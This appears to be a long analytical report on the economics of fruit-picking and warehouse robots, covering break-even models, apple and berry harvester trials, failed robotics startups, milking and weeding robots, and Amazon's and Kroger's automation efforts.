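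California's strawberry season is much longer, from April to early October, but the harvest is uneven. According to the 2016 budget by Bolda and colleagues, 26 percent of the crop ripens in July and only 5 percent in April. A fleet of robots large enough for July would use 19 percent of its capacity in April and 55 percent over the whole season. If it had no other work in winter, it would use 32 percent over the year.

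Delbridge avoids this waste by using one machine on a 50-acre field and hiring people for the peak. The machine then stays in use but picks at most half of the fruit. Under this plan, a grower still needs a large crew in June and July but has less work to offer in spring and autumn. Pickers who rely on a seven-month season might find two months of work less attractive, and the grower might have to pay more to hire them.

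An owner could instead move the robot between regions as their crops ripen, or use it for other jobs. Charlton and colleagues report that engineers and growers expect the most economical machines to prune, thin and spray as well as pick. For Dutch pears, Wageningen University & Research expects picking with a multi-purpose robot arm to cost 14 cents a kilogram, the same as by hand, if only 20 percent of the robot's costs are charged to picking. If all of them were, picking would cost 70 cents. Neither figure includes supervision.

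### Which improvements matter most

We can compare the possible improvements by how large each would have to be, on its own, to raise the apple robot's break-even price from $79,046 to $150,000, a price that Charlton and colleagues use in some of their tests.

| What changes | Baseline | Needed for $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly labour cost | $18.79 | $22.10 |
| Cycle time, if the robot covers more acres | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
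| Cycle time, if it stays on 40.5 acres | 5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Extra damage | 5 points | 3 points |
| Length of season | 900 hours | 1,520 hours |
| Robots per operator | 2 | No operator |
| Picking efficiency | 60% | Not reachable; 100% gives $147,000 |

Labour costs needed the smallest proportional change, and they have already risen enough. Gallardo's figure of $23.75 an hour is above the $22.10 needed, although the court case over guest-worker pay could raise or lower it. Among the factors engineers control, speed and damage matter most. A faster robot uses less operator time and fuel per bin and can pick more bins in a season. Reducing damage is worth nearly as much, and is essential for fruit like Honeycrisp.

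For apples, picking efficiency is the least important factor, although developers often report it. In this model, people pick whatever the robot leaves at no extra cost per bin. If the robot is already busy all season, higher efficiency adds nothing, because the robot picks more apples per acre but covers fewer acres. If leftover apples took 25 percent longer to pick, each extra ten points of efficiency would be worth more than twice as much on a fixed 40.5 acres. For strawberries without a follow-up crew, efficiency is the most important factor. At a piece rate of $1.90, raising it from 70 to 80 percent is worth $2,760 an acre, while speeding up the 70 percent robot from 11 to 9 seconds a berry is worth about $1,470.

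Faster arms tend to bruise more fruit. For the apple robot on 40.5 acres, cutting the cycle time by a second raises the break-even price by about $38,000, while each extra point of damage lowers it by about $36,000. The faster cycle is therefore worthwhile only if it adds no more than about one point of damage, or about two points if the robot can use the saved time to pick more acres.

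## How farm robots perform and which ones farmers buy

The break-even models use assumed values for a robot's speed, picking efficiency and damage rate, which field trials measure on real plants. In recent trials, apple-picking robots succeeded in about four-fifths of attempts, but the tests lasted only a few days and left out much of what a grower would have to pay for. Several companies that tried to build a business on such machines have closed or sold their technology. Dairy farmers, by contrast, have been buying milking robots since the 1990s.

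### Two generations of an apple robot

Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the Michigan State University robot during the 2024 harvest, and the current version in October 2025.

| | 2024 robot | 2025 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Two commercial orchards in Michigan | Two commercial orchards in Washington State |
| Testing time | One morning and one afternoon | Four sessions |
| Sample | 607 apples | 1,738 attempts at 195 stops |
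| Success rate | 80% of apples, with retries | 80% of attempts |
| Cycle time of one arm | 8.29 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| Arm speed setting | 60% of maximum | 95% of maximum |

The 2025 success rate matches the 2024 rate under a stricter measure. In 2024 an apple counted as a success even if the robot needed several tries, and the robot got only 70 percent on the first try. In 2025 every failed try counted against the robot, so it has probably improved by about ten percentage points, although the trees may explain some of the gain. Zhu and colleagues credit the shorter cycle time mainly to smoother arm movements. The higher speed setting may also have helped, but it leaves little room for further gains from the same motors.

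Together, the two arms could make an attempt about every 3.8 seconds. At 80 percent success, that is around 770 apples an hour. The Gala budget that Charlton and colleagues used implies that a person picks about 1,400 apples an hour, and Gallardo's newer budget, with larger apples, implies about 1,000. The robot therefore picks at 55 to 75 percent of one person's pace, not counting the time it takes to move between trees.

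The published cycle times exclude the time the operator takes to drive to the next tree and line up the platform, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge limits the machine's output. The robot made about nine attempts at each stop, which would take the two arms 34 seconds. If moving and lining up took another 30 seconds, output would fall to about 400 apples an hour.

Nine attempts is also very few for a whole tree. At the Gala budget's yield, each tree in an orchard with 1,500 trees an acre would carry around 110 apples. Unless workers had already picked much of the fruit, the robot probably left most of it behind, so its picking efficiency could be far below 80 percent.

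The results also leave out about 55 of the roughly 250 trees in the trial because the researchers were still calibrating or adjusting the machine when it worked on them. That is reasonable for measuring how well the arms work, but a grower would have to pay the operator during adjustments too.

Damage varied by apple variety. Shortly after harvest in Michigan, 98 percent of the robot-picked EverCrisp apples made the top grade, about the same as apples that people picked and sent through the robot's conveyors. For Pink Lady apples, the share was 85 percent when the robot picked them and 99 percent when people did. Both groups went through the same conveyors, so the robot's suction and twisting probably caused the difference.

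In Washington, the researchers stored Nicoter apples for a month before inspecting them. At the faster arm setting, 11.8 percent of the robot's apples had punctured skin and 2.4 percent had bruises, compared with 6.5 and 1.3 percent of the hand-picked apples. If packers rejected all of these apples, the robot's packout rate would be about six percentage points below the rate for hand picking, close to the 7.2-point gap at which Charlton and colleagues' robot is worth nothing to a grower. But each group had fewer than 200 apples, and the robot did more damage at the slower setting than at the faster one, so chance may explain some of the difference. A third of the robot's apples had also lost their stems.

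Better AI could prevent many of the failed attempts. In 130 videos from 2024, the researchers found 207 cases of leaves or branches interfering with the vision software, 159 of apples growing too close together, 101 of strong sunlight and only 80 of problems with the vacuum system. One failure could have several causes. These counts support Binder's view that control holds robots back more than hardware does, at least for the apples within reach. The newer robot no longer has the sunlight problem. Better software would help less when no camera can see the apple or when a branch knocks it off the suction cup.

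Extra arms could raise output faster than better software. *Fast Heuristic Scheduling and Trajectory Planning for Robotic Fruit Harvesters* (Zhu and Vougioukas, University of California, Davis, 2025) simulated a machine with up to 12 arms. One arm picked 0.17 fruits a second and 12 arms picked 2.21, or nearly 8,000 an hour, about as many as six to eight people pick. But the simulation assumed that the machine knew where every fruit was and that no branches were in the way. Extra arms also helped less when fruit was sparse, as it would be with apples that ripen unevenly, because fewer are ripe at each round of picking.

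### Blueberries and kiwifruit

Ripe and unripe blueberries grow side by side in tight clusters, so a robot that picked them one at a time would be slow. *CLASP* (Xia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes two soft silicone bands around a cluster and rolls them against the fruit. Ripe berries came off at an average pull of 0.66 newtons, compared with 2.47 newtons for unripe ones. A pull between these values should remove the ripe berries and leave the others for a later round.

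On ten bushes at a research farm in Georgia, the robot grasped 23 of 25 clusters (92 percent) by itself. This rate doesn't measure how many of the ripe berries came off.

The gripper picked 32 berries a minute, about 29 of them ripe (90 percent), while a person picked 55, about 54 of them ripe (98 percent). The researchers placed the gripper on each cluster by hand, so its speed doesn't include the time the arm needs to find and reach the cluster.

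Finding the clusters may be the bigger obstacle. The robot's search camera could see only 29 of 72 clusters because leaves and stems hid the rest. If the robot grasped 92 percent of the visible clusters, it would grasp only 37 percent of all clusters from a single viewpoint. To find more, it would need to look from several positions, which takes time.

The robot-picked berries were 15 to 21 percent less firm than hand-picked ones. But Xia and colleagues measured the robot-picked berries about five hours after picking and the hand-picked ones immediately, so the delay may account for some of the difference.

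The parts for the machine cost $3,326. At that price, a grower could afford slow robots if one person could look after many of them, but in the trial someone still had to drive the robot between bushes by remote control.

Branches and wires get in the way of robots picking New Zealand kiwifruit, even though growers train the vines over a frame and the fruit hangs below the canopy. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, designed a picking mechanism that could reach just over 80 percent of the fruit, compared with less than 70 percent for the best earlier one. Even with perfect software, neither mechanism could have reached Ting's break-even threshold of 95 percent.

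### What happened to the harvesting companies

| Company | Crop | Business model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant Robotics | Apples | Planned to operate its robots for growers under contract | Closed in 2021 |
| Advanced Farm | Strawberries, then apples | Monthly rent for strawberry robots | Closed in 2025; CNH bought the technology |
| Tortuga AgTech | Strawberries and grapes | Fleets of robots on growers' farms | Sold its technology to Oishii in 2025 |
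| Tevel | Tree fruit | Early commercial revenue | Raised another $18 million |
| AgriDynamics Robotics | Apples | Still testing a prototype | Will test in Washington State from 2027 |

Abundant Robotics estimated that its machine could reach 50 to 90 percent of the apples on a tree and pick one every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, which is faster than a person. *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business* (Crowe, 2021) reports that the company planned to double its robots' working year by moving them between hemispheres, with a 90-day harvest in each. But the company had raised only $12 million, could not raise more, and closed after running only small commercial trials. It blamed a lack of market traction during the pandemic.

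Advanced Farm got further. Matt Conroy, a manager at Good Farms in Oxnard, California, told Future Farming that he rented three of its strawberry robots for about $5,000 each a month. They worked ten hours a day, six days a week, from January to June. One operator moved them from row to row, and a crew followed to pick the berries they left. Each robot picked about 30 pounds an hour, while a person could pick as many as 70.

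The rent comes to about $19 per hour of work. Matching a person who picks 70 pounds an hour would take 2.3 robots and cost $45 an hour before the operator's pay. A slower person who picks 35 pounds an hour would cost the same as the robots at about $22 an hour. Conroy said the robots did not make economic sense yet, but that growers had to let companies keep working on them.

The rent included maintenance and varied with how much the robots picked, so Advanced Farm carried much of the risk. The company would have earned roughly $30,000 per robot for six months at Good Farms.

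The company's own figures were much more optimistic. In a presentation to growers, *2021 Annual Santa Maria Strawberry Field Day* (2021), advanced.farm advertised up to 500 pounds of fruit per hour of human work, while Conroy's three robots and one operator picked about 90 pounds an hour. The company aimed to cut growers' costs by up to 30 percent and their workforce by up to 60 percent. By then, its robots had picked more than 100,000 pounds of strawberries for sale, which one fast picker could pick in about 1,400 hours, less than a year of full-time work.

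Advanced Farm then moved into apples. Hammerich, in *Robotics Company Advanced.Farm Successfully Pivots To Apple Picking*, calls such a change of crop rare for a farm robotics company. FreshPlaza's *Robotic apple picking tech acquired to boost automation efforts* reports that several Washington growers tested the apple robot in 2024 and that it met performance expectations. But the company closed before the 2025 harvest. Its founder, Kyle Cobb, estimated that it needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons to reach the market.

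Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall advanced farm shuts down work on apple harvester* reports that Advanced Farm stopped work on its harvester after growers were unable to provide the money it needed. Jeff Cleveringa, who sits on the state's fruit research commission, said: "The industry needs to know we were close." The apple industry was in a downturn, caused partly by the cost of labour, and venture capital for farm technology had dried up. Expensive labour makes a robot more valuable, but it also leaves growers with less money to invest in one.

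The closure is therefore only moderate evidence against the robot. A company can run out of money while its product is improving, and CNH, a farm machinery maker that had invested early, bought the technology, hired most of the technical staff and reportedly intends to keep working towards a commercial product. But $5 million to $10 million is a small sum for an industry as large as apple growing, and someone would probably have provided it if the 2024 tests had shown large and certain savings.

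Tortuga had the largest fleet of these companies. Robotics & Automation News' *Summer Berry Company partners with Tortuga AgTech* (2023) reports that one British grower used 52 of its robots to pick strawberries, forecast yields and treat pests with ultraviolet light. By the time of its sale, Tortuga had 150 robots and had spent $50 million over eight years, according to AgFunderNews' *Oishii acquires Tortuga AgTech’s IP, assets, and engineering team*. That is about $333,000 per robot, but most of the money may have gone into research, and a larger fleet would have spread that cost over more robots.

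Tevel makes fruit-picking robots that fly up to the fruit. Fruitnet reports that the tractor maker Kubota was among the investors in Tevel's $18 million funding round. The company dates from 2016, and Israel Innovation Authority's *TEVEL AEROBOTICS TECHNOLOGIES LTD* lists it as having 70 employees and "Initial Revenues". The funding suggests that investors still believe in fruit-picking robots, but it doesn't show how much growers save by using them.

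### The next test in Washington State

Zhaojian Li and Kyle Lammers, two of the researchers behind the Michigan apple robot, founded AgriDynamics Robotics in 2025, according to MSU Innovation Center's *Innovation of the Year*. The company plans to refine its prototype at a new test site in the Yakima Valley, the centre of Washington's fruit industry. Reservoir, the venture behind the site, announced it in October 2026 and expects to open it in spring 2027. Robotics companies will be able to test machines there in working orchards, according to Clarridge (2026), *Robots are coming to Washington's apple orchards*.

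Reservoir's founder, Danny Bernstein, told Clarridge that each arm of the AgriDynamics robot can pick an apple in three to four seconds, nearly as fast as a skilled person. That is about twice the speed in the 2025 trial. The prototype may have improved that much, but three to four seconds also matches the 3.65 seconds per attempt that Zhu and colleagues measured indoors for both arms together. If Bernstein meant both arms together, the robot is about as fast as before.

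Michigan State University's *Apples ready for harvesting* says the robot cuts labour costs by 20 percent. That would save about $450 of the $2,255 an acre that hand picking costs in the Gala budget. In Charlton and colleagues' model, extra damage alone costs the grower $999 an acre, so the saving would be worthwhile only if the robot damaged much less fruit than in that model, or if the 20 percent already allowed for damage and the cost of the machine.

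Ag Information Network's *Agridynamics Robotics* suggests the robot could be available soon. Washington growers are likely to wait for local results. Ines Hanrahan, who runs the state's fruit research commission, told Clarridge, "A machine that hasn't been through a Washington growing season isn't ready for one."

A full season would provide much of the data that the published trials lack: hours lost to breakdowns and moving, apples left on the tree, and damage across thousands of bins. Reservoir already has a similar project in Yuma, Arizona, that gives robotics companies access to 500 acres of commercial crops, according to Western Growers' *Reservoir Expands Specialty Crop Innovation Network to Arizona* (2026).

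### Robots that milk, weed and spray

On a farm with a milking robot, a cow walks into a stall when she wants to, usually for the feed inside. The machine reads her electronic tag, cleans her teats, finds them with a camera or laser, and attaches the milking cups. Tens of thousands of dairy farms now use these robots, even though finding and handling a living animal's teats sounds at least as hard as picking an apple.

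The most obvious advantage of milking robots is that they have work every day of the year. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 and lasts ten years. At 5 percent interest, its annual capital cost is about $19,400, or $2.66 an hour if it milks for 20 hours a day. An apple-picking robot with the same annual capital cost would cost $21.60 an hour over a 900-hour season.

A milking robot's mistakes also do little harm. If the arm fails to attach a cup, it tries again or the cow comes back later, and the milk is still there. But a fruit-picking robot that grips an apple badly may damage it so that it can only be sold for juice, and a strawberry it misses may rot before the next picking round.

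The cow also comes to the machine. Every milking takes place in the same stall under the same lighting, and the robot can store the position of each cow's teats from earlier visits. Farmers can breed cows with suitable udders and remove from the herd the few that never adapt. An orchard robot has to find different fruit at every stop, among leaves and in sunlight that changes through the day.

Farms with milking robots still need people to fetch cows that do not come by themselves, clean the equipment and answer alarms at night. The financial gain also depends on whose labour the robot saves. A large farm can compare the cost of the robot with the wages of its milkers. A family that milks its own cows may value being free of fixed milking times, even if its profit does not rise.

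Weeding has some of the same advantages. A weed the machine misses can wait for the next pass, and vegetables grow in straight rows at regular distances, so they are easier to tell from weeds. The season lasts only part of the year, but a grower can use the same machine on several crops. In their Danish calculation, Sørensen and colleagues put the break-even price of a weeding robot about 50 percent above its assumed cost, a wider margin than those for fruit.

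That calculation was for organic farms, where growers cannot use chemical weedkillers and often have to weed by hand. On other farms, a robot may have to compete with cheap weedkiller instead of paid workers. A working machine doesn't guarantee its maker steady business. Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company that sells laser weeding machines, recently cut jobs, Clarridge reports. Aigen, also in Washington State, is still developing a solar-powered weeding robot.

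Some orchard jobs suit robots better than picking does because they don't involve touching the fruit. Bonsai Robotics makes technology that steers orchard sprayers without a driver, and Skysense uses autonomous drones to scare birds away from cherries and blueberries.

In the New Zealand kiwifruit project, the harvester struggled to reach fruit between wires and branches, but a pollinating machine that Bell helped build could find flowers and spray them with pollen while driving at up to 1.4 metres a second, about walking pace. The spray only had to land on the flowers, so the machine did not need an arm to reach each one.

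| Job | Time in use | Cost of a mistake | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking | Every day | Usually a short delay | Cows, in an identical stall |
| Weeding | Much of the growing season | A weed until the next pass, or a lost crop plant | Plants, in regular rows |
| Spraying pollen | The flowering period | Some wasted pollen or a missed flower | Flowers and canopy height |
| Picking fresh fruit | One to seven months | Fruit lost or sold for less | Position, ripeness, leaves and light |

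Utilisation alone cannot explain which robots sell, since a pollinating machine has an even shorter season than a harvester. The pollinating machine can make up for this by covering a lot of ground quickly, but a harvester handles fruit one piece or cluster at a time and loses money on each one it damages.

### Changing the farm to suit the robot

Growers can remove some of these difficulties by changing how the plants grow. Xia and colleagues cite a trial of an earlier Michigan apple robot that succeeded 82.4 percent of the time in a well-pruned orchard and 65.2 percent in a dense one, using the same fruit-detection software. This 17-point difference is larger than the robot's apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025. They also cite a strawberry robot whose first-attempt success rate ranged from 50 to 97.1 percent, depending on how the fruit was growing.

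For strawberries, the usual change is to grow the plants in raised troughs, called tabletops, so the berries hang over the edge in plain view. Most Californian strawberries grow in the ground, where leaves often cover them. Washington State University's *Automating the harvest* points out that researchers had tested earlier robots on hanging fruit in laboratories. The university's own robot blows leaves aside with a puff of air before it picks. A robot's success rate on tabletops is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in a Californian field.

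Breeders can change the plant to suit the machine, as they did with the processing tomato. In 2021 Advanced Farm and the University of California, Davis began evaluating new strawberry varieties for robotic picking. A berry on a longer stem, for example, would be easier to see and to grip without touching its neighbours. Growers who replant every year pay much less for a new variety than for a new growing system.

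Apple growers face a larger expense if they have to replant an orchard as flat fruiting walls. The break-even model gives a rough limit on what they could afford. If a robot gains a grower $248 an acre each year, before counting its purchase price, the grower could spend up to about $3,100 an acre on new trees that last 20 years, at 5 percent interest, but would have nothing left to pay for the robot. With Gallardo's newer figure of $835 a year, the limit would be about $10,400 an acre.

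By comparison, one acre in the Gala budget brings in about $31,800 of sales a year, and newly planted trees bear little fruit in their first years. The grower would save on picking and packing in those years but would still have to buy and plant the trees. Replanting a healthy orchard just to suit a robot would therefore be hard to justify. A grower whose trees are due for replacement can choose a flat canopy for much less extra cost, so the spread of picking robots depends on how quickly growers renew their orchards.

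Growers have more control in greenhouses, where workers can hang plants at a fixed height and remove leaves, and rain does not stop the machines. In December 2026 the Japanese company Tokuiten began trials of a cherry tomato robot with two commercial greenhouse operators, according to *Japanese tomato grower takes harvesting robots into commercial greenhouse trials* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The robot uses suction, like the Michigan apple robot.

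Oishii, which bought Tortuga's technology, has gone furthest in adapting its farm to robots. It grows strawberries indoors under artificial light all year, so a robot can pick in every month and every row can look much the same. HortiDaily's *This is critical to scaling our operations* describes a fleet of robots that works around the clock at Oishii's main farm in New Jersey. Tortuga's robots had worked in tunnels and greenhouses, where crops and light change with the season.

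Oishii said at the time of the purchase that Tortuga's technology would halve its harvesting costs and let its robots outperform people. The Salata Institute's *Building Climate-Resilient Farming with Robotics* (2025) puts the technology's picking accuracy at 97 percent, but does not say whether that is the share of berries found, of picking attempts that succeeded, or of fruit fit for sale. Fruitnet (2026) reports that investors have since put another $150 million into Oishii.

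But an indoor farm has to pay for the building, lighting and climate control that make its robots' work easier. Oishii sells premium strawberries, while many other vertical farms have gone bankrupt. Suppose robots cut the cost of picking a tray from $5 to $2.50. An indoor grower would still be worse off than an outdoor one picking by hand if the building and electricity added more than $2.50 a tray.

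## When warehouse automation pays

A warehouse already has much of what Oishii had to pay for to make its strawberry robots' work easier: a roof, constant light, a flat floor and year-round work. Robots have spread much further in warehouses than in orchards, but most warehouse robots carry things, and people still pick up most of the individual goods.

### Why robots moved shelves first

Until 2012, employees walked the aisles of Amazon's warehouses and took products off the shelves, according to BloombergQuint. Amazon then bought Kiva Systems, which made robots that could bring whole shelves to a worker. Amazon had to completely redesign its warehouses to use them, and the Kent warehouse was one of the first it built for them.

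Simple robots are well suited to carrying warehouse shelves. The shelving units, called pods, all have the same underside, and the robots navigate by reading markers on the floor. A stalled robot delays an order but seldom damages anything. The robots also save a lot of labour, because pickers used to walk miles in a shift.

Grasping the goods is much harder. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts goods on shelves, a job the company's workers do more than 14 billion times a year. A single warehouse holds over a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so the robot often has only rough figures for an item's size and weight. The goods sit tightly packed in fabric compartments, behind elastic bands that keep them from falling out. To add another item, the robot has to pull the bands aside, push the other goods over without crushing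 them, and let go without anything springing back out.

Taking goods off the shelves is difficult in its own way, because the customer wants one particular item. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot that has to find that item in a crowded, flexible compartment whose contents keep changing, then remove it without dragging out the items next to it.

Amazon ran competitions from 2015 to 2017 to encourage research on these tasks. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams that entered the first contest, in which robots took items from a warehouse shelf. The robots had to handle tens of different products. Hudson and colleagues add that researchers had paid much less attention to dropped and damaged goods, which matter a great deal to a business.

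Selling even simple carrying robots does not guarantee a profit. Zebra Technologies bought the robot maker Fetch for $290 million in 2021 and is now winding down the business it built around Fetch, according to WarehouseAutomation.ca's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*.

### One order through the Shreveport warehouse

Amazon opened its most automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. The table, based mainly on Amazon's own description, shows how an order for a bottle of hand soap and a book moves through the building.

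| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Putting the goods into storage | Employees at workstations |
| Fetching them when an order arrives | Mobile robots |
| Taking each item out | Employees at workstations |
| Moving items into the right bin | Sparrow, a robot arm with suction cups |
| Packing | Employees, with machines that make bags to fit |
| Sorting parcels | Two robot arms, Robin and Cardinal |
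| Taking carts of parcels to the dock | Proteus, a mobile robot |
| Loading the truck | Employees |

The last row comes from an older Amazon warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, where people moved orders from the robots onto a truck (Fortune, 2024).

Most of the handwork comes before the goods are packaged. In Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), the New York Times reporter Karen Weise describes visiting Shreveport, where she saw large areas with almost no one in them and others where many people were doing work that robots could not yet do efficiently or consistently. Packing makes the goods uniform, so every later step is easier to automate. Soap, books and toys all go into boxes and envelopes with flat faces that a suction cup can hold and a label that a camera can read.

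Robots are starting to reach the truck as well. UPS has bought hundreds of machines to unload trailers, according to WarehouseAutomation.ca.

### How well robots pick and stow

Amazon's engineers have published success rates for several of these tasks, and the rates are lower when the goods are more varied and the space is tighter.

| Task | Share of attempts that succeed | Sample |
|---|---|---|
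| Lifting parcels off a conveyor | 98.2% | 1 million picks |
| Lifting loose goods out of a pile | About 92% | About 430,000 picks |
| Fitting goods into crowded shelves | 85.9% | 100,000 attempts |

The parcel figure comes from *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that adjusts where the suction cups of a Robin arm land. The software cut missed picks from 2.23 to 1.80 percent. Amazon's Robin arms were already handling up to 6 million packages a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). At that volume, the improvement would prevent about 26,000 missed picks daily. After most misses the arm simply tries again, but if a package falls off the conveyor, a person has to fetch it, and it can block the machine.

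*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 11 successful picks of loose goods for every failure. The hard cases include heavy boxes, plush toys, clear plastic containers and round bottles. A suction cup can also damage a book or pull open a box. Amazon says Sparrow, which does similar work, can handle more than 200 million different products, but that does not mean it lifts them successfully on every attempt.

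These rates are lower than the 99 percent or more that roboticists quoted to Rivière and Denain for picking robots in commercial use. The two sets of figures may measure different things. If a robot misses an item and lifts it on the next try, a warehouse might count one success, while Amazon's engineers count a failure and a success.

The shelving robot is one half of Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in May 2025 as its first robot with a sense of touch, and the other half picks items. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the types of items the company stores, at speeds comparable to those of its staff, and can signal for human help with the rest. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from 6 robots to 30.

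A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor, which takes it to a rack beside the Vulcan robot. Cameras photograph the pod, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment and chooses an item to fit. The robot holds the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their inner faces. A thin aluminium plank pushes the other goods aside, a separate machine holds the bands open, and the belts feed the item in. Sensors measure the force throughout. Hudson and colleagues found that the robot needs both force sensing and vision, which partly supports Brooks's argument about touch, although the robot has no hand or anything like a fingertip.

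In March 2025 the robots shelved an average of 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor shelved 243. One person can feed three robots, so one person working with robots can get 672 items an hour onto the shelves. But in 9.3 percent of attempts the robot failed to fit the item in but kept hold of it, which only lost time. In 4.8 percent it dropped something, damaged something or left a problem for a person to fix.

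By a rough calculation, shelving an item by hand costs 8.0 cents at $19.50 an hour, the starting wage at Shreveport, while feeding the robot costs 2.9 cents an item. If a person needed a minute to deal with each of those mistakes, that would add 1.8 cents an item and reduce the saving from 5.1 cents to 3.3 cents.

The robot damaged something in about one attempt in 400. If people damaged nothing and each incident cost Amazon more than about $12, the damage would cancel the whole saving, even before counting the cost of the robot. People do damage goods too, so the real threshold is higher. But Hudson and colleagues write that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays at very low levels. As with the apple robot, the labour saved on each item is small compared with the item's value.

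Amazon has reduced the problem by giving Vulcan the work that people do worst. The top rows of a pod are about eight feet up, and employees need a stepladder to reach them. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only those rows, the people doing the rest would work 4.5 percent faster.

The robots have probably improved since. In a separate test at one station, new software raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, against a design target of 300. Much more flexible software exists, but its reliability varies. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) tested a general learned model on soft parcels in a warehouse layout. The model succeeded in 63 percent of 60 grasps in one arrangement and 75 percent of 60 in another.

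### What Amazon planned

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post that reproduces an October 2025 New York Times report, describes internal strategy documents from Amazon's automation team. The team expected robots to save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. BloombergQuint reports that Amazon's logistics managers used to put savings of a penny or two an item on their résumés.

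| | Amazon's internal figures |
|---|---|
| Cost of the automation plan | Less than $10 billion |
| Savings, 2025 to 2027 | $12.6 billion |
| Hires avoided by 2027 | More than 160,000 |
| Hires avoided by 2033 | More than 600,000 |
| Copies of the Shreveport design by the end of 2027 | About 40 |
| Long-term goal | Automate 75% of operations |

In the documents, the 600,000 are people Amazon would avoid hiring, not employees it would lay off. Many people read the figure as dismissals, and headlines such as Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) encouraged this. Amazon had almost 1.2 million employees in the United States and expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Its executives hoped to reach that volume without adding to the workforce, which would otherwise have grown to about 1.8 million.

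Some warehouses would have fewer jobs. Amazon is refitting one in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, which had roughly 4,000 workers. In an internal analysis, Amazon projected that the warehouse would process 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, which would cut labour per item by up to about 36 percent. Amazon planned no layoffs there and expected to shrink the workforce by not replacing people who left. A man who lived nearby told the Times that he had checked Amazon's hiring site constantly and had not seen a job listed there for five months.

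Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group inside the company and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its worldwide operations, said that Amazon has a history of using savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at new delivery depots in rural areas. This is good reason not to treat the figures as a forecast for the whole company, but Amazon did not dispute that they were the automation team's targets. The Times also reports that Amazon's board had pressed executives to do more with less.

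The savings are about what the avoided hires would have cost in wages, benefits and payroll taxes. If those hires built up evenly to 160,000 over the three years, Amazon would avoid 240,000 years of work and save $52,500 for each. A full-time worker on Shreveport's starting wage earns about $40,600 a year, or $52,700 with 30 percent added for benefits and payroll taxes.

Shreveport had about 2,000 employees and 1,000 robots when the Times reported on it. According to the documents, it employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Halving the workforce requires productivity to double, but Amazon's public estimate was a 25 percent gain, which would reduce the workforce by only 20 percent.

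Whether the design pays could depend on whether it cuts staff by a quarter or by half. If Amazon spent the whole $10 billion on the 40 copies, each would cost $250 million, or about $32 million a year over ten years at 5 percent interest. A building that needs 2,670 people without robots would save roughly $35 million a year with a quarter fewer staff, which barely covers the equipment before maintenance. With half as many staff, it would save $70 million. The true cost per building is probably well below $250 million. Forty such buildings could account for only about a third of the 160,000 avoided hires, so part of the $10 billion must be for other sites.

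### How many items it takes

Suppose a company spends $10 million on an installation that lasts ten years. At 5 percent interest, the installation costs about $1.3 million a year. If the robots save 30 cents an item, the company has to handle about 4.3 million items a year to break even, or nearly 12,000 a day. At half that volume it loses about $650,000 a year, and at twice the break-even volume it gains about $1.3 million a year.

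Amazon's volume is high enough for warehouse automation to pay. Even a $250 million installation would break even at about 300,000 items a day, and the company's Kent warehouse can handle more than a million. But few other companies ship that much from one building.

Another company might also struggle to save 30 cents an item. At $19.50 an hour, 30 cents pays for 55 seconds of work, but a person shelves an item in about 15 seconds, so a machine that only shelves items could not save that much. A company would have to remove labour from several steps, as Amazon is trying to do at Shreveport, and the steps would have to keep pace with one another.

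The economist Daron Acemoglu told the Times that once Amazon finds out how to automate profitably, the methods will spread to other companies. Other companies may adopt the machines, but those with fewer orders would have to recover the machines' cost from fewer items.

### Kroger's empty capacity

Kroger, the largest American grocer, ran into this problem with online orders. In 2018 it agreed with Ocado, a British online supermarket and technology company, to build robotic warehouses that would fill these orders for home delivery. The goal was 20 warehouses, according to RetailWire's *Has Kroger Discovered the Limits of Automated Warehouses*. In November 2025, with eight open, Kroger announced that it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, in January 2026.

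Bloomberg's *Kroger to Close Delivery Centers, Take $2.6 Billion Hit* (2025) reports that Kroger expected to record a charge of about $2.6 billion. Most such charges are impairments, which a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. This one covered the network's disappointing results as well as the closures, so it is not the cost of the three warehouses alone. Ocado said it would receive over $250 million in compensation. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports that Kroger later put the payment at $350 million.

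Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, blamed the warehouses' locations. He told Grocery Dive that Kroger had put them outside cities, where too few people ordered and vans had to drive a long way to reach customers. The warehouses did not process enough orders to pay for the technology. Online grocery shopping had also grown less than the industry had predicted during the pandemic.

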